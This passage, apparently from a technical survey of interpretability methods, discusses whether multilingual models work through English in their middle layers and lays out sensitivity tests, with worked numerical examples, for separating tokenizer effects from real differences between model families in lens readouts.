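|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16 (47%) | 17 (50%) | 24 (71%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 (56%) | 19 (59%) | 28 (88%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 (41%) | 14 (44%) | 24 (75%) |

Qian and Scherrer report that a logit-lens probe, which involves no intervention, agrees with the layers they found by patching. The depths also resemble those in Llama-2-70B, where English words became dominant 51% of the way through the layers and Chinese words at 89%. The agreement is useful evidence because patching changes a state and measures the language of the finished text. It doesn't score the middle layers against the vocabulary, so missing tokens and spelling variants can't produce the result in the same way.

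Patching still does not show that models translate through English. The good run's prompt requested English, so its state should carry a signal to write English whether or not English is the default. A copied state may also have no effect in early layers because later layers can recover the requested language from the rest of the prompt. The evidence for a late switch to other languages comes from weaker effects. Copying states changed the output language in at most 44% of cases from Khmer to Chinese, 12% between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and 8% between Ukrainian and Russian.

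The evidence best supports the view that English has a privileged place in the middle layers of several models, especially those trained mostly on English. Middle-layer states lie closer to English tokens, and a signal to write English takes effect earlier than signals for the other languages tested. None of the experiments shows a model choosing an English word and then translating it. Later patching work by members of Wendler's group, which Bayazit and colleagues cite, suggests that models don't do this, because output language and concept could be partly separated.

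### Checks for a claim about language

Anyone using a fitted lens to claim that a multilingual model works in English should refit the lens in at least two languages, and refit it in one language on different texts to measure ordinary variation. An English readout that also appears with a lens fitted on Chinese text is much better evidence than one from an English fit alone. Fitting a J-lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts took about 11 hours on one GPU, so two languages with two fits each would take about 44 hours per model. The plain logit lens can't be refitted, but comparing it with lenses fitted in each language can show whether its readout depends on the method. A comparison between model families should use the same fitting texts for both.

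A second kind of probe is most informative when it is biased towards a language other than English. On a translation from French to Chinese, a geometric probe is likely to lean towards French and a tuned lens towards Chinese. If both still indicate English in the middle layers, neither bias can easily explain the result. If they don't, the claim isn't refuted, but the analyst should limit it to closeness to English tokens, which is what the logit lens measures. Agreement would be much weaker evidence on a translation from English, because the geometric probe could be responding to the prompt.

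The remaining check is to intervene on the hidden states. The analyst can estimate the direction that separates English from other languages, remove it in the middle layers while the model translates from French to Chinese, and compare the effect with removing a random direction of similar strength. If the Chinese answer stays correct, the model probably didn't need the English component at those layers and positions. If the answer has the wrong meaning, that strengthens the case that the model translates through English.

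The direction has to come from the states themselves, not just from features that look English. Qian and Scherrer edited Gemma's states using hand-picked features that seemed specific to each language, which left the share of English output at 0% to 5%. Copying whole states or adding the average difference raised it to between 76% and 97%.

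## Sensitivity tests for a difference between model families

Suppose an analyst finds that concepts appear more often, or at earlier layers, in model A's readouts than in those of model B, which is from another family. A *sensitivity test* repeats the comparison with one choice changed, to see whether the finding depends on that choice. Each test covers only some of the ways a tokenizer can produce such a difference, so the analyst needs several.

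In a constructed example, an analyst writes 600 questions, each with an unstated middle step that is a single English word, such as "spider" in a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Each model's tokenizer encodes 400 of the 600 words as single tokens, and 200 words are single tokens in both. A question counts as a hit if its word reaches the J-lens's top ten at any layer in a band fixed beforehand. On the 400 words that are single tokens in its own tokenizer, model A scores 62% and model B scores 42%, a gap of 20 points.

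The table lists five tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | Extra work | Result to expect if the tokenizer produced the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the shared words | none | the gap shrinks |
| Change the grouping rule | none, if the full scores are saved | the gap changes size or sign with the rule |
| Stratify or regress by tokens and variants | token counts and word frequencies | the gap disappears among words that both tokenizers treat alike |
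| Shuffle the concepts, or use random tokens | rescoring, repeated over many draws | the gap remains when the concepts no longer fit the questions |
| Split words artificially | new runs of both models | splitting costs one model much more than the other |

### From 20 points to 6

On the 200 shared words, model A scores 60% and model B scores 54%, a gap of 6 points. The other 14 points of the original gap may not be due to the tokenizers, because the set of words changed as well. The comparison no longer includes the 200 words that only A's tokenizer keeps whole, on which A scored 64%, or the 200 that only B's keeps whole, on which B scored 30%.

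B's extra words may be harder, for instance if its vocabulary has more entries for rare names. In that case the word lists produced most of the gap. Or A may really be much better with less common words, which would be hard to see in the shared set because it contains mostly common ones. Either explanation is consistent with the drop from 20 points to 6.

The same difficulty arises when measuring how a token affects a model. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* that words inside and outside a vocabulary aren't comparable groups, because tokenizers choose their entries by criteria such as frequency.

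To separate the explanations, the analyst has to score all 600 words in both models. Many of the words lack a token in one model, so the analyst uses a carrier prompt to derive a whole-word direction for every word. Suppose these directions reproduce the token results wherever a model has the token, and the missing figures are as follows.

| Words | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
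| 200 whole in both | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 200 whole only in A | 64 | 50 | 14 |
| 200 whole only in B | 28 | 30 | −2 |

Let $m$ be A's lead on any given word and $t$ the benefit a model gets from having a token for it. The gap is then $m+t$ on the words that only A keeps whole and $m-t$ on those that only B keeps whole:

$$m = \frac{14 + (-2)}{2} = 6 \qquad\qquad t = \frac{14-(-2)}{2} = 8$$

A's lead is 6 points on all three groups of words, so the shared set didn't understate it. The benefit of having a token can't explain the original gap, because each model had a token for every word on its own list. The remaining explanation is the difficulty of the words. Without tokens for them, B scores 50% on A's extra words and would score 22% on its own extra words (30% minus the 8-point benefit). A's extra words are therefore 28 points easier. Extra words make up half of each list, so this difference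 contributes 14 points to the gap.

If A were really better with less common words, both lower rows would instead show a gap of about 34 points. The comparison on shared words would then have understated the difference.

This calculation assumes that a token helps both models equally and that whole-word directions work equally well in both. The analyst can check the second assumption on the shared words, which also have token scores.

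### Changing the grouping rule

The next test keeps the 200 shared words and changes which tokens count as each word. Suppose A's lead is 6 points when every token competes separately, 4 when each word gets the score of its highest-scoring form, 5 when each word gets the sum of its forms' scores, and 9 when the first token of any form counts. A leads under every rule, but its largest lead is more than twice its smallest.

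The 9 is the least reliable of these figures because first-token matching also counts other words that start with the same token. If the difference between the models had changed sign between the largest form and the sum, the analyst could not have claimed that either model was ahead.

Agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks because they all use the same lens and unembedding matrix. If the lens fits A better than B, the results will favour A under every rule. Detecting this requires refitting the lens or using a second probe.

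### Stratifying by tokens and variants

A word that is a single token in both models can still have more surface variants in one vocabulary than in the other. Suppose 120 of the 200 shared words have equally many forms in both vocabularies, and the gap on these is 4 points. On the other 80, B's vocabulary has more forms and the gap is 9 points, which makes the average gap over all 200 words 6 points. Since the gap is larger where B's spellings compete with one another, variants probably account for about 2 of the 6 points.

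A regression can handle several properties at once and include all 600 words:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1 M+\beta_2 T+\beta_3 V+\beta_4\log F$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a hit, $M$ is 1 for model A and 0 for model B, $T$ is the number of tokens in the word, $V$ is the number of variants in that model's vocabulary, and $F$ is the word's frequency in ordinary text. If the tokenizer explains the gap, adding $T$ and $V$ moves $\beta_1$ towards zero. Each word appears once for each model, and these two results are not independent, so the analyst should cluster the standard errors by word.

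Wang used this kind of regression in the study of repeated nouns, with word frequency, model, sentence frame and word category as predictors. Frequency had a small but reliable effect on how far a noun's probability fell. The model and the sentence frame together explained about 60 times as much of the variation as frequency did.

With only two models, no regression can separate the tokenizer from everything else that is constant within a model. $\beta_1$ includes the effects of vocabulary size, training data and how well the lens fits. Adding a model that shares a tokenizer with another family, as OpenELM does with Llama 2, would help more than adding a third family with its own tokenizer.

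### Shuffled concepts and random tokens

A lens may show certain words regardless of the question. To measure this, the analyst pairs each question with another question's target word and counts hits as before. If A scores 5% with these shuffled words and B scores 3%, at most about 2 points of the 6-point gap could come from words that A's lens shows everywhere. If the shuffled rates were 12% and 6%, such words could explain the whole gap.

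A second version replaces each target with a random word of similar frequency and with the same number of variants. Matching by frequency is important because the lenses differ in how common their predicted tokens are. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that in early layers, the tuned lens's top predictions are mostly very common tokens, while the logit lens's are mostly tokens outside the thousand most common. Tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary are mostly rare, so they would seldom appear in an early tuned-lens readout and would make its baseline too low.

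Shuffling is especially useful when a test depends on judging whether tokens fit a concept. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a language model receives a description of a behaviour that researchers trained into another model, and marks which of the top 100 logit-lens tokens are relevant to that behaviour. A judge that has the description may mark unrelated tokens as relevant. The paper also applies the judge for one family of models to the variants of another, which is close to shuffling the concepts.

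Like the swap test for Concept Lens, these controls can rule out a mere association with the topic only if the swapped targets come from questions on the same topic.

### Splitting words artificially

The last test changes how the input is tokenized. Every question contains a clue, such as "web", and a tokenizer that splits the clue may make the concept harder to infer. Suppose both tokenizers keep the main clue whole in 150 of the 200 questions, and only A's does in the other 50. In the 150, the analyst splits the clue into the same two fragments for both models and counts hits again. A's hit rate falls by 6 percentage points and B's by 12.

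If natural splits lower B's rate by 12 points, as artificial ones did, then the 50 questions with split clues, a quarter of the set, lower its overall rate by 3 points. That would be half of the remaining gap. If artificial splits had barely lowered B's rate, split clues would have been an unlikely explanation for the gap.

The result depends on where each word is split. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama 2 rebuilds "advanced" well from `_ad` and `vanced`, but not when the word is split before the final `d`. The analyst should therefore try several splits of each word, using only fragments that exist in both vocabularies.

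Factors other than the tokenizer also affect how well models cope with unfamiliar splits. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) finds that stronger models are more robust to these splits and that the robustness arises during instruction tuning, the stage that trains a model to follow requests. Models without this training can interpret the text, but they treat the splits as misspellings and imitate them, and their output gradually becomes nonsensical. An instruction-tuned model and an untuned one would therefore give different results in this test even if they had the same tokenizer.

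A small drop means that a model can rebuild the word, as Concept Lens's results on split words also suggest. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models can do this even when they receive a word one character at a time, and that they use the rebuilt words in later reasoning. A large drop is harder to interpret because the model was trained on "web" as one token and almost never on its fragments, whereas it was often trained on words that its tokenizer always splits. The 3-point estimate is therefore probably too high.

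### Words at the edge of the vocabulary

Lesci and colleagues found a way to measure the effect of having a token without using artificial splits. Byte pair encoding adds tokens one at a time, so a 32,000-token vocabulary includes the 31,990th candidate but not the 32,010th, although the two are about equally common. Comparing candidates just above and below the cutoff therefore separates the effect of having a token from the effect of the kind of word.

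They trained Llama-style models from scratch, because developers don't usually publish the candidates that just missed the cutoff. In a window of 5,000 candidates around it, they fitted a line with a jump:

$$Y_v = f(\gamma_v) + \psi W_v$$

$Y_v$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the characters of candidate $v$, $\gamma_v$ is the candidate's place in the order, $f$ is a straight line, and $W_v$ is 1 if the candidate became a token. The jump $\psi$ is the effect of having a token.

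In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability at the cutoff was −7.72 for strings with their own token and −10.60 for strings without one. The difference of 2.88 means that the same string is roughly 17 times as probable when it has its own token. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference in log-probability was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The effect was similar at 340 million parameters and didn't shrink during training, so it may not disappear in larger models.

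These are output probabilities from small models trained on English, so they don't show how much a token changes an intermediate readout. They do make it plausible that the 8-point benefit in the constructed example is a real effect on the model. A lens study could use the same design, with a whole-word score in place of $Y_v$.

### Three families and one hot dog

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) shows how much the method of reading hidden states can matter. It compares Phi-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". A logit lens on either sentence mostly shows common words such as "not" and "more". Tuomi subtracted one sentence's hidden state from the other's to remove what the sentences have in common, then applied the unembedding matrix to the difference.

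At the word "dog" in "hot dog", the best food token ranked 0 (the top) in Phi-2, 17 in Pythia and 60 in Qwen. These ranks alone could have led an analyst to conclude wrongly that only Phi-2 represents the food meaning there. When Tuomi compared "hot dog" with five other kinds of dog and averaged the differences, the ranks became 1, 3 and 20, so Qwen's readout still didn't show the food meaning clearly. But a linear probe trained on clear food and animal nouns classified the "dog" in "hot dog" as food with a probability of at least 0.99 in all three models, so the information was present in every family.

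The tokenizer is probably only a small part of the reason. Tuomi gives a threshold that a token's alignment with the difference must exceed to stand out from chance:

$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{d+2\ln(2V)}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary size, $d$ is the number of entries in a hidden state, and alignment is the squared cosine between the difference and the token's row. The threshold depends more on $d$ than on $V$. With 50,000 tokens and 2,560 entries, it is 0.89%. Reducing the hidden state to 1,536 entries raises it to 1.48%, and then tripling the vocabulary raises it only to 1.62%.

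Tuomi also compared five networks that differed only in their random starting values. They all drew the same distinction, but the overlap between their top-ten lists was 0.08, where 1 would mean identical lists. Two families can therefore show different words for a concept without any difference in tokenizer, training data or architecture. If a second training run of the same model exists, the analyst should check how much the two runs differ before interpreting a difference between families.

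### Fixing the tests in advance and reporting them

An analyst who runs many tests and reports only some of them can support almost any conclusion. The plan should therefore be written before anyone looks at the results. It should name the word list, the layers and positions, the main grouping rule, the reasons for excluding data, the result expected from each test if the tokenizer is responsible for the difference between families, and the smallest difference that would matter.

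*What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* is a good example of how to run these tests. Before the runs, it set a margin for each comparison, equal to the smallest difference that would matter. A result is an *effect* if a significance test rejects zero, *equivalent* if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin, and *inconclusive* otherwise. This way, failing to find a difference doesn't count as proof that there is none.

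In the constructed example, suppose that 40 of the 200 shared words are hits only in A and 28 are hits only in B. The difference of 12 words is the 6-point gap. Its standard error is 4.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from −2 to 14 and the 90% interval from −1 to 13. With a margin of 5 points, the result is inconclusive. If the proportions stayed the same, it would take about 360 shared words for the 95% interval to exclude zero, so a larger shared set would be more useful than another grouping rule.

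When any of several tests could establish a difference, the threshold for significance has to be stricter. The paper uses Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of five p-values with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Rules for excluding data can matter as much. One of the paper's training runs collapsed, and including it would have produced a false effect of 13.5 points. The paper excluded the run under a general rule about failed runs and reported the exclusion.

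It also lists its failed predictions. A second study tested six conclusions from a first study, of which two held, three did not, and one remained open. A lens comparison should include a similar list, with every grouping rule and control the analyst tried. In the example, the analyst would report the 20-point gap, the 14 points due to the word lists, the remaining 6 points with their interval, the range of 4 to 9 points across grouping rules, and the estimate that split clues could account for 3 points. Reporting only the 20-point gap or only the inconclusive 6 points would mislead readers in opposite directions.

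### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

Tests on two released model families can't fully separate the effects of the tokenizer from those of training, but training new models with different tokenizers can. Several groups have trained such models.

Altıntaş and colleagues built the fourteen TokSuite models with tokenizers from existing systems, including Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2. Each model has about a billion parameters, not counting its token vectors, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Tokens that appear in several vocabularies started with the same vector in every model, so the random starting values match as far as possible.

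Altıntaş and colleagues equalized training steps across models, so they couldn't also match the amount of text. A hundred billion tokens are about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer, which works with single bytes, and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's. The team matched the amount of text in four additional models and reported that it didn't explain the differences in robustness.

The main test used questions that nearly all the models answer correctly, such as one about the capital of France. Native speakers then rewrote the questions with typing errors, missing accents, unusual formatting and other changes that alter the tokens but keep the meaning. Averaged over the kinds of change, the share of original accuracy lost ranged from 17% for the model with the TokenMonster tokenizer to 27% for the one with Tekken, the tokenizer of a Mistral model. With stylized Unicode characters, the models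 lost 53% on average, but the one with XGLM's tokenizer, which first converts these characters to ordinary letters, lost only 11%.

TokenMonster's vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and comes from English text, so its lead wasn't due to size or coverage. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it does well because it avoids separate tokens for variants such as "hello" with and without a leading space. This is a guess, because the fourteen tokenizers differ in many ways at once. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) also evaluates these models and reaches the conclusion in its title. On one English benchmark, the model with BERT's tokenizer scored 0.36, and the other thirteen scored between 0.70 and 0.82.

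Evidence about scale is limited. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy. This suggests that model size has only a small effect on robustness, but the comparison covers only one tokenizer and does not measure readouts.

*What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* isolates the effect of giving words with the same root a common token. Many Amharic words share a three-consonant root and differ in their vowels. The paper compares a tokenizer that gives each root its own token with a *scrambled* version that assigns the root tokens at random. Both versions split each word into the same number of pieces, so any difference between them must come from grouping words by their real roots.

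Small models then learned to find names in Amharic news. Their F1 scores run from 0 to 100 and penalize both missed names and false alarms.

| Comparison | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled roots against byte pair encoding | +4.25 | −3.39 |
| Real roots against scrambled roots | +4.86 | +4.65 |
| Real roots against byte pair encoding | +9.11 | +1.25 |

A direct comparison with byte pair encoding would have shown a large benefit in the first study and no clear benefit in the second. The scrambled control showed that real roots helped by almost the same amount in both studies.

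The method of reading had an even larger effect. When the classifier in the first study used only the first token of each word, every root-based tokenizer scored slightly below byte pair encoding, though none significantly, but when it averaged all the tokens of a word, they all scored 7 to 9 points above byte pair encoding. In two pretrained models, the choice changed the score by less than a point. The large effects come from models with only one or two million parameters, so they are a reason to test both methods in a lens study, but they can't be used to estimate how much the choice will matter there.

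In the largest of these projects, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. They tested the main models, which have 1.27 billion parameters, on 31 languages. They measured bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode a byte of text, where lower is better.

In all 31 languages, results varied more between tokenizers than between training runs with different random seeds. Tokenizer rankings differed between languages, and 16 of the 54 tokenizers ranked first in at least one. Results tended to be more sensitive to the choice of tokenizer in languages with less training data. A tokenizer effect measured in English may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect in Bengali. Meister and colleagues also grouped tokenizers that differ only in minor settings, because near-copies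 don't provide independent evidence. Model families whose vocabularies have a common origin, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, need to be grouped for the same reason.

Bits per byte isn't neutral between tokenizers, however. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, consider untrained models that give every token the same probability. Such a model needs $\log_2 V$ bits per token, so its score is

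$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, and the two changes don't cancel. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gets the best score, even though all the models are untrained. A lens user can run the same check by applying a measure to untrained models with each tokenizer. If the scores differ, the measure favours one of the tokenizers even before training.

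Schaeffer and Koyejo also found that bits per byte predicts task scores poorly among trained models with different tokenizers. The strongest of four correlations was −0.30, on a set of mathematics problems. A tokenizer effect on one outcome therefore doesn't imply an effect on another, including lens readouts. TokSuite, the Amharic and Hausa experiments and the 54-tokenizer project all measure behaviour or task performance, not what a vocabulary lens shows.

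### The missing lens experiment

Two projects look inside models with different tokenizers, but they use probes on arithmetic tasks rather than the logit lens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models to add six-digit numbers. The number vectors came to encode remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 when the tokenizer grouped three digits, but not when it stored most six-digit numbers as single tokens. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) varied the input and output tokenizers of small arithmetic models separately and probed each layer for the digits of the answer. The first result shows that a tokenizer can change what a model represents, so a gap caused by the tokenizer isn't necessarily an error of the lens.

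Nobody appears to have published a lens analysis of the TokSuite models or the 54-tokenizer set. The TokSuite models are public, so an experiment could start without training new ones. Excluding ByT5, whose tokenizer has almost no whole-word tokens, leaves thirteen models and 78 pairs. The experimenter would write questions with an unstated middle step, keep those that all thirteen models answer correctly, and fit a J-lens to each model on the same passages. The logit lens would provide a second readout that needs no fitting.

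For each pair, the experimenter would measure the gap in hit rates on each model's own words, on the shared words, and on all words with whole-word directions. The 78 gaps would show how large a difference tokenizers can produce when the architecture and training mixture are the same. If gaps of 6 points were common on the shared words, a 6-point gap between Llama and Qwen would need no explanation beyond their tokenizers. If the gaps rarely exceeded 2 points, something else would probably be contributing. The most direct comparison would be between the two TokSuite models that use the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 tokenizers.

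Random variation between training runs is the main obstacle, given how little the top tokens overlapped in Tuomi's five networks. A single run for each tokenizer can't separate the tokenizer's effect from this variation, so the experimenter would need repeated runs for at least a few tokenizers. Meister and colleagues already have repeated runs for five tokenizers. Models with about a billion parameters may also fail to form the unstated step, so the experimenter should confirm by intervention that they use it before interpreting any gap in the readouts.
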